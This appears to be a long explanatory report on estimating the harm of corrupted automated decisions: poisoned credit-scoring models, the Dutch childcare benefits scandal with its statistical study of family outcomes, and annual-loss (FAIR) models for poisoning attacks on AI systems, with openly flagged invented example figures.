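A similar calculation can show in advance which decisions are easiest to corrupt. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a clean image classifier and measures the smallest single-step change to its settings that would make it give a chosen wrong answer. Cases that needed only a small change were easier to poison. A lender could use this method to choose which applications to review by hand, because it requires no knowledge of an actual attack. It does not identify the poisoned records.

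### Why the clean decision is a probability

After correcting the records, the lender retrains the model and reruns the stored applications. But training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the records, so two models trained on the same clean data can produce different decisions for some applicants. Reusing the original random seed, the number that fixes these choices, does not solve the problem, because the corrected records still change how training proceeds.

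The effect of poisoning depends partly on chance in the same way. Xu and colleagues made 900 attacks on image classifiers, each intended to make a model mislabel a particular picture of an aeroplane. The altered images made up 1% of the training data, and the team repeated each attack with eight random starts. About 59% of the attacks succeeded all eight times, 24% succeeded four to seven times, and 17% succeeded at most three times.

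Xu and colleagues also trained clean models from 100 random starts and recorded how consistently they labelled each picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on the least consistent pictures, but the rate was as low as 47% for some wrong labels on the most consistent ones. If credit models behave similarly, poisoning most easily changes decisions on borderline applicants, for whom it is also hardest to tell what a clean model would have decided.

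The lender can retrain the clean model many times and use the share of runs that approve an applicant as the probability that a clean model would approve them. Suppose a poisoned model approved 10,000 loans and the lender trains 100 clean versions. Every version approves 8,800 of the loans and refuses 800, and half the versions approve each of the remaining 400. The expected number of wrong approvals is 800 plus half of 400, or 1,000. A single retraining would also identify around 1,000 wrong approvals, but about 200 of them would be identified by chance, and another run would identify a different set from the 400.

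The lender should also check how many borderline applicants the poisoned model refused. If it refused none, it was too lenient with borderline cases, and the 200 belong in the total. If it refused 400, it approved half of all borderline applicants, as a clean model would have, and the right total is 800.

### What the wrong approvals cost the lender

Suppose the lender made 1,000 wrong approvals and each loan was for $10,000. Of these borrowers, 20% default, compared with 8% of those a clean model would have accepted, a difference of 12 percentage points. The lender loses 60% of the loan on each default, after counting everything it collects from the borrower. **These figures are invented.** The extra loss is:

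1,000 loans × 0.12 × $10,000 × 0.60 = $720,000

The calculation leaves out the interest from borrowers who repay. On a three-year loan at 12%, a lender that borrows at 4% earns about $1,300. How this changes the total depends on what the lender would otherwise have done with the money.

| | Lent to safer borrowers instead | Not lent at all |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defaults | 120 | 200 |
| Loss on those defaults | $720,000 | $1,200,000 |
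| Interest | $156,000 lost, because 120 fewer borrowers repay | $1,040,000 earned from 800 borrowers |
| Net loss | $876,000 | $160,000 |

A lender with plenty of money and too few good applicants is in the second situation. Its wrong approvals led to 200 defaults but cost it relatively little, because interest from the other 800 borrowers covered most of the loss. If the default rate had been below about 18%, the lender would have made a profit on these loans. The 200 borrowers who defaulted may still have suffered badly, but the lender's accounts don't include that harm.

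### Waiting for the defaults

Few borrowers default in the first months, so most of the loss appears later. Lenders plot the share of eventual defaults that have appeared by each age of a loan. The table applies an invented curve of this kind to the $720,000. The last column shows the 95% margin of error from chance alone for an estimate of the total made at each point, assuming the lender knows the curve and the normal default rate exactly.

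| Age of the loans | Share of defaults so far | Extra defaults so far | Visible loss | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 12 | $72,000 | $200,000–$1,240,000 |
| 1 year | 35% | 42 | $252,000 | $450,000–$990,000 |
| 2 years | 80% | 96 | $576,000 | $550,000–$890,000 |
| 3 years | 100% | 120 | $720,000 | $570,000–$870,000 |

After six months, the lender can divide the visible $72,000 by 10% to estimate a total of $720,000. Insurers use similar calculations for claims that nobody has reported yet. But the 10% comes from the curve for ordinary loans, and wrongly approved borrowers may default sooner. If 20% of their defaults have already appeared after six months, dividing by 10% gives twice the correct total. A recession, by contrast, raises defaults among all borrowers and at every loan age. The lender can allow for this by comparing the wrongly approved loans with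 properly approved ones from the same month.

The Equifax fault lasted three weeks, so all the affected loans are about the same age. If a model stays poisoned for two years, some loans are two years old when the poisoning is discovered and others are new. Dividing their combined losses by a single percentage would give the wrong total, so the lender has to estimate the losses on each month's loans separately and add them up.

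### Borrowers whose repayment nobody sees

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 of 1,500 applicants and 80 default. If it had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 5.3%, if all 500 refused applicants had repaid, to 38.7%, if none had. The lender cannot narrow this range from its own data without assumptions about the people it refused.

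Poisoning that makes a model too strict is therefore harder to notice than poisoning that makes it too lenient. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 8% would have defaulted. With the same figures as before, the lender gives up about $1.2 million in interest and avoids $480,000 in defaults, so it loses about $716,000 if it leaves the money idle. This loss is almost the same as the $720,000, but it won't show up as defaults. The default rate may even fall, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. If each refusal costs the applicant $500, as in the earlier example, the applicants lose another $500,000.

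The missing outcomes also make it harder to retrain the model. If the poisoned model refused nearly everyone in some group for a year, the lender has almost no recent repayment records for that group, and correcting the false labels does not add any. Wrong approvals make retraining easier because they show how well people whom a clean model would have refused repay their loans.

Credit bureaus can show how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. However, those who found a loan elsewhere may have been the safer ones, and a higher interest rate may have made them more likely to default. A less biased method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model refuses. If the lender approves 100 of them and 20 default, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. With the same loans as before, the test costs $120,000 in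 defaults and earns $104,000 in interest, a net cost of $16,000. The lender has to start the test before it suspects any poisoning, because the results take as long to arrive as the defaults.

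## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: tracing harm through family lives

Wrong credit scores mostly cost people money, but in the Netherlands, wrongful demands to repay childcare benefit also led to lost jobs, lost homes and broken marriages, and perhaps to children being taken into care. The problems began around 2004 and continued for more than a decade. Government statisticians later compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no average effect on child protection, but the margin of error was wide enough that hundreds of families could still have been harmed.

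### From a risk score to a debt

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs and gave applicants without it higher risk scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The fault was in the design, and no outsider tampered with the model.

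A high score only drew officials' attention to an application. The large debts came from the recovery rules, which Statistics Netherlands (CBS) summarises in *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022). If a parent had forgotten a signature or left part of their own contribution unpaid, officials reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €9,000 and still owed the childcare provider €300 would have to repay all €9,000. Officials also investigated parents in groups, which exposed innocent ones to intensive checks. Parents accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a suitable repayment plan. Until mid-2016, officials could stop a benefit before looking at the evidence.

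### How much of the damage was due to the model

In *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, calls it a small but important part of the scandal. A parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 blamed many others. According to NL Times (2020), the committee criticised cabinet and parliament for an "iron-clad law" and found that efforts to increase efficiency and fight fraud had left little or no room for individual circumstances. It also found that Eric Wiebes, a former cabinet member, had known about the disproportionate consequences for parents since August 2017.

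Some parents would have become victims whatever score the model gave them. A team at the tax authority investigated organised abuse of the benefit, and *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a page from the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, lists these group investigations as one way parents wrongly lost their benefit.

CBS found that 29% of victims were born in the Netherlands to two Dutch-born parents, compared with 78% of other applicants. Poverty explains only part of this gap. Among applicants with similar incomes, education and households, those of Turkish origin were still about nine times as likely to become victims as those of Dutch origin. Either the citizenship input or group investigations that concentrated on particular communities could have produced such a pattern, so the victims' backgrounds do not establish its cause.

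The model affects how many honest parents officials investigate, and the rules affect how much each investigation costs the family. Because these two effects multiply, even perfect records would not let us divide the damage neatly into a share for the model and a share for the law. **The figures in this table are invented.** They assume 1,000 investigations of honest parents with a neutral model and 1,500 with a biased one, and that each costs the family €300 under proportionate rules and €9,000 under all-or-nothing rules.

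| | Proportionate rules | All-or-nothing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | €0.3 million | €9 million |
| Biased model | €0.45 million | €13.5 million |

The actual damage is €13.5 million. A neutral model would have prevented €4.5 million of it (33%), and proportionate rules would have prevented €13.05 million (97%). Both percentages are correct, although they add up to 130%. The Shapley value, which is a convention for dividing blame and not a measurement, gives shares that add up to 100%. It averages the damage each cause adds when it comes first and when it comes last. Here it assigns 18% of the extra damage to the model and 82% to the rules.

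When estimating the harm from a poisoned model, an estimator can normally take the rules as given and needs only the difference between the two rows. The same bias costs €150,000 under proportionate rules and €4.5 million under all-or-nothing rules.

### From debt to broken families

Parents qualify for the benefit only if they work, study or are preparing for work. When officials stopped the benefit, a parent who could not pay for childcare without it might have to give up work, and so lose the entitlement too. Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021), which reproduces a BBC report, describes demands for tens of thousands of euros, lost homes, and relationships that broke down under the pressure.

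The press article *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* describes one mother, Leysner, who was a student with three children under six when she received a bill for over €100,000. The stress of the bill and of her own mother's cancer diagnosis led to depression and burnout, and she separated from the children's father. The ordeal lasted nine years.

Several counts show how many victims' children went into care.

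| Published | Children | Period and source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Over 1,100 | 2015–2020, national statistics |
| November 2022 | 2,090 | Since 2015, national statistics |
| September 2023 | 1,819 | Linked data from 2005 onwards |

The first two counts come from Dutch News' *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care* (2021) and NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (2022). The third comes from the Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023), which linked records from the benefits office, the child protection board and the courts. The number nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022 largely because the government had recognised more parents as victims. According to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, removals rose in proportion to the number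 of victims' children, and the statistics include no data from before 2015 and no reliable data on voluntary placements.

None of these numbers measures the harm the scandal caused, because some of the children would have gone into care anyway. Multiplying the probabilities of the intermediate steps would raise the same problem as the beta-blocker estimate, because no source gives those probabilities for the same families. Comparing the final outcomes of affected and unaffected families avoids this problem.

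### Matching affected families with similar ones

CBS made this comparison at the justice inspectorate's request. It looked at child-protection measures, which are court orders that put a family under supervision or transfer custody to a guardian. It could not study removals separately because there were too few for a reliable comparison.

By 1 July 2022 the government had recognised more than 25,000 parents as victims but had fully examined only about 7,500 of their files. CBS needed those examinations to know when the harm began. Its child-protection data covered 2011 to 2021, and it wanted one year of data before the harm and three years after, so it kept parents whose harm began between 2012 and 2018. After further exclusions, 4,100 parents remained.

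The other 1.26 million applicants in the study were a poor comparison group. Of the victims, 44% were in the poorest fifth of households, against 11% of the others, and about half were single parents. Both characteristics make child-protection measures more likely. CBS therefore matched each victim with one similar applicant, using 11 characteristics:

- **Background:** country of origin and age at the birth of the first child
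- **Household:** type of household, number of children, years of receiving childcare benefit, and whether the parent had claimed for a child who was not legally theirs
- **Money and education:** household income, the parent's education, and unpaid health-insurance premiums
- **Other problems:** use of mental health care, and a household member whom the police had registered as a suspect

CBS required an exact match on origin, number of children and year. It combined the other characteristics into a propensity score, which estimates the probability that a parent would become a victim, and chose the unaffected parent with the closest score. Two matched parents can therefore differ in income or education, as long as the groups are alike on average. CBS found no significant differences between the groups on any of the 11 characteristics.

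CBS matched victims with other people using only characteristics from before the harm began. If it had matched on later income, it would have compared victims whom the scandal had made poor with people who were poor for other reasons, and missed part of the scandal's effect.

CBS then applied difference-in-differences, the method Li and Zhou used for the opioid alert. The table uses CBS's published results to calculate the share of families with at least one measure.

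| Families | Year before | At any time in the three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,100 affected | 2.6% | 4.0% | +1.4 points |
| 4,100 matched | 2.7% | 4.0% | +1.3 points |
| Difference | | | +0.1 points |

The share rises in both groups partly because the second period is three times as long. In the unmatched group, the share was below 1% before and about 1% afterwards. Victims were about four times as likely as other applicants to face a measure, but no more likely than applicants with similar characteristics. CBS also found no significant effect when it looked separately at low-income families, single parents and people with a migration background.

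### What the comparison could have missed

The standard error of the 0.1-point difference is 0.6 points, which gives a 95% range from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of about 1.3 points. An increase of 1.3 points would mean about 50 extra families in the study. If all 25,000 recognised parents were genuine victims and resembled those in the study, the same increase would mean about 320 extra families, almost a third of all their families with a measure. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because CBS's calculation treats a family's situation before and after as unrelated. Even so, the result is consistent with both no effect and serious harm to a minority.

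A summary heading in the first published version made the stronger claim that being a victim does not increase the chance of a measure. CBS changed the heading in January 2023 to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average, according to the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2023). The findings stayed the same.

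CBS notes that it did not know how much each family had to repay, so its analysis treated a demand for €1,500 the same as one for €50,000. Suppose one family in ten faced a very large debt, and that debt raised the family's chance of a child protection measure by 10 percentage points. The average over all victims would rise by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

Another weakness is that the study could miss harm that took years to develop. CBS dated the harm from the first wrongful correction in the tax authority's system, but a family may have felt nothing until a letter arrived or collection began. If several years then passed before the family lost its home and the parents separated, a court order could fall outside the three-year window. Leysner's nine years suggest that such delays are possible. The study also leaves out everyone whose harm began before 2012.

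Some of the matched families may have been victims too. CBS removed every household with a registered victim, but parents were still coming forward. Matching selects people who resemble victims, so it is more likely to select victims nobody has recognised yet. If unrecognised victims made up a tenth of the matched group, the measured effect would be about a tenth too small.

Matching can't account for characteristics that nobody recorded. Grandparents who live nearby, for example, may help a family through a crisis and keep a child out of care. If the affected families had more such help than the matched ones, that help could hide an effect of the scandal. The two groups had nearly equal rates in the year before, which is some reassurance, because a large hidden difference would probably have shown up then.

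In *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt* (2023), a written exchange in parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked for an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval, of how many children had gone into care because of the scandal. The minister, Franc Weerwind, replied that the group was too small for a reliable estimate. He agreed that individual cases mattered even if they were few, and referred to the justice inspectorate, which was studying at least twenty families in depth.

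Researchers at the University of Groningen had proposed another approach in 2022, which was to search case files for a demonstrable link between the repayment demands and a judge's decision, according to a reply to the Tweede Kamer. CBS declined to take on such work, explaining in *Zienswijze op Amendement lid Omtzigt* (2023) that its legal task is statistics and that it may not publish results traceable to individuals. An independent commission later analysed files and spoke to children and parents for *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). The Dutch government's response, *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), recognised that unfair claims had hurt these children first and the care orders had hurt them again.

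A case file can show that a wrongful demand caused a family's debt and that the debt contributed to the family's crisis, but not whether the child would have stayed at home without the demand. A matched comparison, like the count of extra boiler failures, gives a total but cannot identify individual cases. A finding of no average effect is therefore a poor reason to reject an individual claim. The finding also does not cover stress, health, relationships or money problems, which CBS did not study.

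### Putting an amount on a family's loss

Compensating a family for its actual loss requires estimating its clean outcome, the life it would have led if officials had treated it lawfully. How difficult this is depends on the kind of loss.

| Loss | Useful evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Money repaid, with interest and fees | Tax and bank records | Part of the demand may have been justified |
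| Earnings | Payslips, earnings of similar workers | The parent might have left the job anyway |
| Home | Rent, mortgage and arrears records | Other debts may have contributed |
| Health | Medical records | Illness often has several causes |
| Distress and family breakdown | Statements from the family | No market price |
| Harm to the children | School and care records | Effects may take decades to appear |

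Even the first row takes work to fill in. Equifax could recalculate its credit scores by computer, but the Dutch tax authority's system records only that it collected money from a parent. CBS notes that only a full examination of the file can distinguish a wrongful demand from a justified one, such as a correction after a parent's income had risen.

**The figures in this example are invented.** A mother repaid €20,000 that she did not owe. She also stopped work for three years, which reduced her income by €900 a month, or €32,400 overall. If she had a 75% chance of keeping her job without the repayment demand, her expected loss of earnings is €24,300 and her total financial loss is €44,300. The total is €36,200 if the chance was 50%, and €52,400 if she would certainly have kept the job. An assessor could spend months on her employment history and still have to choose a number within this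 range. Her distress would add to the total, by an amount that is largely a matter of convention.

### Fast payment or precise payment

In December 2020 the Dutch cabinet decided to pay every affected parent €30,000. Parents had to report themselves as victims. A quick first assessment then checked whether the tax authority had wrongly stopped or reclaimed their benefit between 2005 and 2019 and whether at least €1,500 was involved. A full review of the file follows, and parents who lost more can ask for further compensation. By 2022 the average payment was about €43,000, according to CBS. At that average, payments to 25,000 parents would total almost €1.1 billion.

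According to Dienst Toeslagen, the government also pays affected children fixed amounts based on their age on 1 July 2023. Age is easy to check, but the harm to each child would be very hard to establish.

A flat sum pays some people far more than they lost and others far less. A payment of €30,000 is twenty times the demand for a parent who had to repay €1,500, but would be less than a third of Leysner's bill. Some people who were not victims also pass the quick assessment. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 such parents had received €30,000 or more, a total of at least €600 million, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC based its figure on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos.

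Full examinations are more accurate but much slower. The government set up its recovery office in 2020, and by July 2022 it had fully examined about 7,500 files. At that rate, the remaining 17,500 would take almost five more years, even if nobody else came forward. The office tried to handle files in the order parents had registered, but appeals from parents who had waited too long for a decision disrupted that order.

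Whether a full check before any payment would have been worthwhile depends on how much it costs and how long it takes. Suppose 40,000 people received the flat sum, and half of them were not victims. The total of 40,000 and the debts below are invented. Checking everyone first would save €600 million, so it would be worthwhile at up to €15,000 per file. But the 20,000 victims would have to wait for their money. If each had debts of €30,000 at 10% interest, a three-year wait would cost them about €200 million, lowering the limit to about €10,000 per file. With a five-year wait, the limit would be about €5,800.

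These limits count the €600 million as a loss, but the overpayments are a transfer from taxpayers to recipients, much as planted recommendations shifted profits between headphone makers. The time that officials, lawyers and doctors spend on assessments is a loss to society as a whole. A finance minister and an economist could therefore disagree about how much checking is justified, even with the same figures.

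Paying a flat sum first and assessing larger losses later gives victims some money early without limiting their compensation. But a first payment of €30,000 for a demand of €1,500 gives people a strong reason to apply even if they doubt that they qualify. A first payment of €10,000 would have cut the cost of 20,000 wrong payments to €200 million, but more victims would have had to wait for a full assessment to recover their losses.

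## Annual-loss models of poisoning attacks

A company deciding how much to spend on protecting an AI model has to estimate the cost of an attack that may never happen, whereas Dutch officials could examine the files of real families. Security analysts usually express this cost as an average loss per year, and researchers have begun to calculate such averages for attacks on AI. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has reliable figures for how often poisoning occurs or what it costs. When the harm is delayed, the result also depends on whether the analyst counts the whole loss or only the money lost within the year.

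### Attacks per year times loss per attack

Annualised loss expectancy (ALE) is the expected number of harmful events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. If a company has a 10% chance each year of suffering a poisoning attack that costs it $10 million, its ALE is $1 million.

The annual-loss measure comes from the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), a manual for government computer centres. The Bureau chose a year because federal agencies budget by the year, not because of how long harm takes to appear. The manual's list of possible harms already included damage to an organisation from "basing decisions on incorrect data".

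The Bureau considered estimates within a factor of ten accurate enough in most cases. For events that had never happened, it recommended common sense. Its example is a payment system in which between 100 and 1,000 people know how to divert a cheque without getting caught. Such a theft will probably happen more often than once in 30 years but less often than once in ten days. The analyst chooses between once in three years and once in 100 days, depending mainly on how many people know the method. This reasoning is harder to apply to poisoning by outsiders, because anyone can publish a web page that ends up in a training set, and nobody can count the people who might want to.

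Soo Hoo points out in *How Much Is Enough?* that annual loss expectancy (ALE) does not separate frequent small losses from rare large ones. A company that loses $10,000 a hundred times a year has the same ALE, $1 million, as one that loses $10 million once in ten years. If each has $5 million in reserves, the first can plan for its losses, but the second goes bankrupt after its first attack.

### The FAIR tree of factors

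Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) divides the two parts of ALE into smaller factors that may be easier to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls FAIR the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk the way insurers do. The table follows the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) and applies it to the company whose model advises on boiler inspections.

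| Factor | Meaning | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often attackers are in a position to act | People with access to the repair records |
| Probability of action | Chance that they then try | Depends on their expected gain, effort and risk |
| Threat capability | Attackers' skill, as a percentile of all attackers | Knowing which records to relabel |
| Resistance strength | Percentile of attackers that the controls can stop | Checks on changes to the records |
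| Primary loss | Cost of the attack itself and of the company's response | Investigating and retraining the model |
| Secondary loss frequency | Share of attacks to which outsiders react | Landlords sue or cancel contracts |
| Secondary loss magnitude | Cost of those reactions | Compensation and lost revenue |

Contact frequency and probability of action together give the number of attempts per year. An attempt succeeds if the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the controls. The yearly loss is then:

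attempts per year × chance of success × (primary loss + secondary loss frequency × secondary loss magnitude)

Analysts can skip the lower levels of the tree and estimate, for example, the number of attempts directly.

The FAIR Institute's *Primary vs. Secondary Loss in FAIR™ Analysis* distinguishes primary from secondary losses by who causes them, not by when they occur. Primary losses come from the attacker and the company's own response, while secondary losses come from the reactions of outsiders such as customers, courts and regulators. A fine is therefore a secondary loss whether it arrives after a month or five years.

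Both kinds are losses to the company. In the boiler example, tenants, landlords and their insurers bear most of the €960,000 in breakdown costs. That share enters the company's FAIR estimate only if they make the company pay. If they cannot prove that the model's advice caused a breakdown, the estimate could be close to zero even though the harm is the same. A regulator could avoid this problem by using the same tree from the tenants' point of view. The FAIR standard also lets analysts measure risk in units other than money, such as injuries.

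### Simulating many possible years

Analysts rarely know any of these factors exactly, so they enter ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain quantities at random many thousands of times. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a simple version in which experts give each threat a yearly probability and a range of losses. For each simulated year, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every threat. If the number is below the threat's probability, the attack happens, and the computer draws a loss from the range. It then adds up the year's losses and simulates another year. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which shows how likely a year's losses are to exceed any given amount.

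In the $10 million example, about 10,000 of 100,000 simulated years would contain the loss. The average annual loss is still about $1 million, but the curve also shows the 10% chance of losing $10 million in a given year, which largely answers Soo Hoo's objection.

Simulating more years reduces only the random error in the average, which is about $190,000 either way with 1,000 simulated years and about $19,000 with 100,000. If the 10% was a guess, the result still depends on that guess.

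Jackson and colleagues also warn that some FAIR-style models treat the factors as independent or nearly so, although a skilled attacker can raise several of them at once. Bayesian networks are one alternative that can represent these dependencies.

### Two applications to AI

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Monte Carlo simulation, with attack likelihoods and ranges of impact as inputs, to estimate an annualized loss expectancy (ALE) of about $1.6 million for a ransomware attack on a machine learning system. Poisoning is one of the scenarios the paper uses to validate its method, but the $1.6 million is not an estimate for poisoning.

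The difference is important because a ransomware victim knows the date of the attack and can add up most of the costs within months. Analysts can therefore take their inputs from published records. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, for example, models ransomware at a financial technology firm and finds a 5% chance that a year's losses exceed $14.9 million. It takes the frequency from an annual Verizon report and the costs from an annual IBM report, but no comparable reports exist for poisoning.

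Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, calculates a yearly loss from poisoning. In his scenario, cybercriminals tamper with the data behind a system that ranks people so that it favours men over women. He enters the following values into a FAIR model.

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
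| Strength of controls | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of fines or judgments | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of fines or judgments | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

All of these inputs are assumptions, and Enríquez gives no source for them. He proposes estimating the fines from regulators' past behaviour, but expects data on fines for unfair AI systems to become available only in the future.

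His 1,000 simulations give an average loss of $55,884 a year. Applying a common formula for the average of a range, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, to his inputs gives 5.2 attempts per year and a loss of about $10,800 per successful attack, or about $56,000 a year if every attempt succeeds. The simulated average is almost the same, so nearly every simulated attempt must succeed. This happens because the attackers' capability starts at 20%, while the controls never exceed 30%.

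If the analyst changed only the controls' rating, to between 70% and 90% with 80% most likely, the estimate would fall more than 500-fold, to less than $100 a year. The FAIR standard describes both capability and resistance as abstract measures, so there is little evidence to check those percentages against.

In 80% of the simulations, the yearly loss was between $30,743 and $87,879. This interval reflects only the ranges that Enríquez chose, so it is not a margin of error. Elsewhere in the article, he lists ten hypothetical poisoning losses of $52,000 to $318,000 each, about 5 to 29 times the average loss per attack in this example. Using those losses would have produced a very different total.

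The article's main proposal is AI value at risk, or AI-VaR. Value at risk is normally the loss that is exceeded in only a small share of years, such as 5%. Enríquez discards the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated results, then takes the 95th percentile of the rest, which is $81,589. Because of the trimming, losses exceed this figure in about 14% of all the simulated years. For rare, severe attacks, the trimming would badly understate the risk. In the $10 million example, discarding the worst tenth of years would remove essentially every year with an attack, and the value at risk would be zero.

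Enríquez counts only lost productivity and fines or judgments. The harm to women who lose a job or a promotion to a less suitable man enters the total only through the fines or judgments, which are at most $14,000 per attack. One woman's lost earnings could easily exceed that.

The FAIR Institute has also adapted its method to AI in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*, which divides the risks of generative AI into five groups, ranging from staff using unapproved tools to active cyber attacks. The institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* argues that occasional false or biased outputs create liabilities that are harder to quantify without a framework like FAIR. FAIR helps analysts list what they need to know, but they still have to find the numbers.

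### When the loss arrives after the year has ended

Suppose again that a company has a 10% chance each year of suffering an attack that eventually costs $10 million. The harm appears gradually, with an outcome lag that follows an exponential curve and averages three years. About half the loss then appears within 2.1 years of the attack, but some takes more than a decade. **These figures are invented.**

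The expected loss from one year's attacks depends on how the analyst counts it.

| What the analyst counts | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The whole loss, in the year of the attack | $1,000,000 |
| The whole loss, discounted at 3% a year to the date of the attack | $919,000 |
| Only money lost before the end of that year | $150,000 |

The last figure assumes that the attack is equally likely at any time of year. The time left for harm to appear therefore ranges from almost a year after an attack in early January to a few weeks or less after one in December. On average, the share that appears before the end of the year is 1 − 3 × (1 − e^(−1/3)), or about 15%. If the analyst counted the 12 months after each attack, the share would be 28%. Either limit reduces the estimate far more than discounting would, since even at 7% a year the discounted loss would be about $830,000.

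The FAIR standard does not fully settle which method to use. It defines frequency "within a given timeframe" but sets no time limit for measuring the size of the loss, which suggests counting everything an attack eventually costs. But one of its example results is a 50% chance of a loss above $100,000 in the next 12 months, and a finance department could easily read this as money lost within those months. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires the analyst to fix a time horizon before multiplying any probabilities. For delayed harm, the analyst needs both a period in which attacks begin and a later cutoff date for counting losses.

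Counting only the money lost each year would be accurate in the long run if it included late losses from earlier attacks, but a new system has no earlier attacks. The next table shows the expected losses of a company that starts using a model in year 1 and faces a 10% risk every year, assuming it never discovers an attack.

| Year | Expected money lost in that year |
|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $390,000 |
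| 3 | $560,000 |
| 5 | $780,000 |
| 10 | $960,000 |

The yearly losses grow more than sixfold, although the risk never changes. An analyst who averaged the first two years would estimate $270,000 a year, about a quarter of the correct figure.

The choice of method can reverse a spending decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and prevents half of all attacks. If the company counts the full loss from each attack, the safeguard saves $500,000 a year and is worth buying. If it counts only money lost by the end of the year, the safeguard appears to save $75,000, which is less than its price.

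The error is even larger for safeguards that detect poisoning instead of preventing it. An audit at the end of each year might find every attack early enough for the company to prevent all the remaining harm, as the boiler company could by inspecting the 1,200 boilers. Such an audit would avoid 85% of the loss, or $850,000 a year, but an analyst who ignored everything after 31 December would value it at zero.

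A forecast of next year's attacks also leaves out any poison already in the model. If the chance of an attack was 10% in each of the past three years and nobody would have noticed one, the chance that the model is already poisoned is 27%. Future losses from those attacks belong in the budget, but safeguards against new attacks will not prevent them.

Monte Carlo simulations can handle delayed harm with one more step. For each simulated attack, the computer also draws a random lag before each part of the harm appears, and records each loss in the year it occurs. Analysts therefore need evidence for the lag as well as for the frequency and cost of attacks, and evidence for the lag is difficult to find.

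### Missing attack rates and costs

Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, measured the frequency of ordinary cyber incidents using 12 weeks of data on 110,924 computers at 23 organisations. Security staff had reported the computer in an incident in about 0.13% of the 952,770 weekly records. Peters and Eian used this data to train a model to predict which computers would have an incident in the following week. Given one computer that later had an incident and one that did not, the model gave the affected one a higher risk about 90% of the time. The method works because analysts discover many incidents quickly. A poisoned model that nobody has discovered would appear in such a dataset as a series of weeks without incidents, so a prediction model would learn to treat it as safe.

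A lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose 100 companies use AI models for a year and none finds any poisoning. If they would have found every attack by the end of the year, the true rate is probably below 0.03 attacks per company per year, because at a higher rate they would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. If they would have found only one attack in ten by then, the rate could be as high as 0.3.

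Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, write that nobody knows the full financial impact of AI incidents because nobody tracks them consistently. Public databases rely partly on crowdsourcing, so they are more likely to include failures that attract attention than losses that a company absorbs without publicizing.

Company reports do not fill the gap. Oxford Economics, where Alfi and Cone work, published *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026) with the technology company HCLTech. It found no explicit descriptions of AI incidents in financial institutions' filings with the US securities regulator. Listed companies have to disclose an incident only if they consider it material. The report cites a Maastricht University study in which the share of US annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but analysts cannot calculate a loss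 rate from such warnings.

Oxford Economics proposes recording each incident's type, cause, impact and background details, such as the kind of AI involved. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* lists five types of incident: operational failures, decision-support errors, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and compliance or privacy failures. The impacts include direct and indirect financial costs. For the boiler company, retraining the model would be a direct cost, and losing customers who no longer trusted it would be an indirect one.

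These categories could eventually supply the cost side of an ALE, but Oxford Economics has not yet tested them with people in the industry. A poisoned model's mistakes may also look like ordinary errors in decision support, and a company that never discovers the tampering will record them that way. For delayed harm, the dates matter as much as the amounts, because calculating an outcome lag requires the date of the corrupted decision and the date of each loss.

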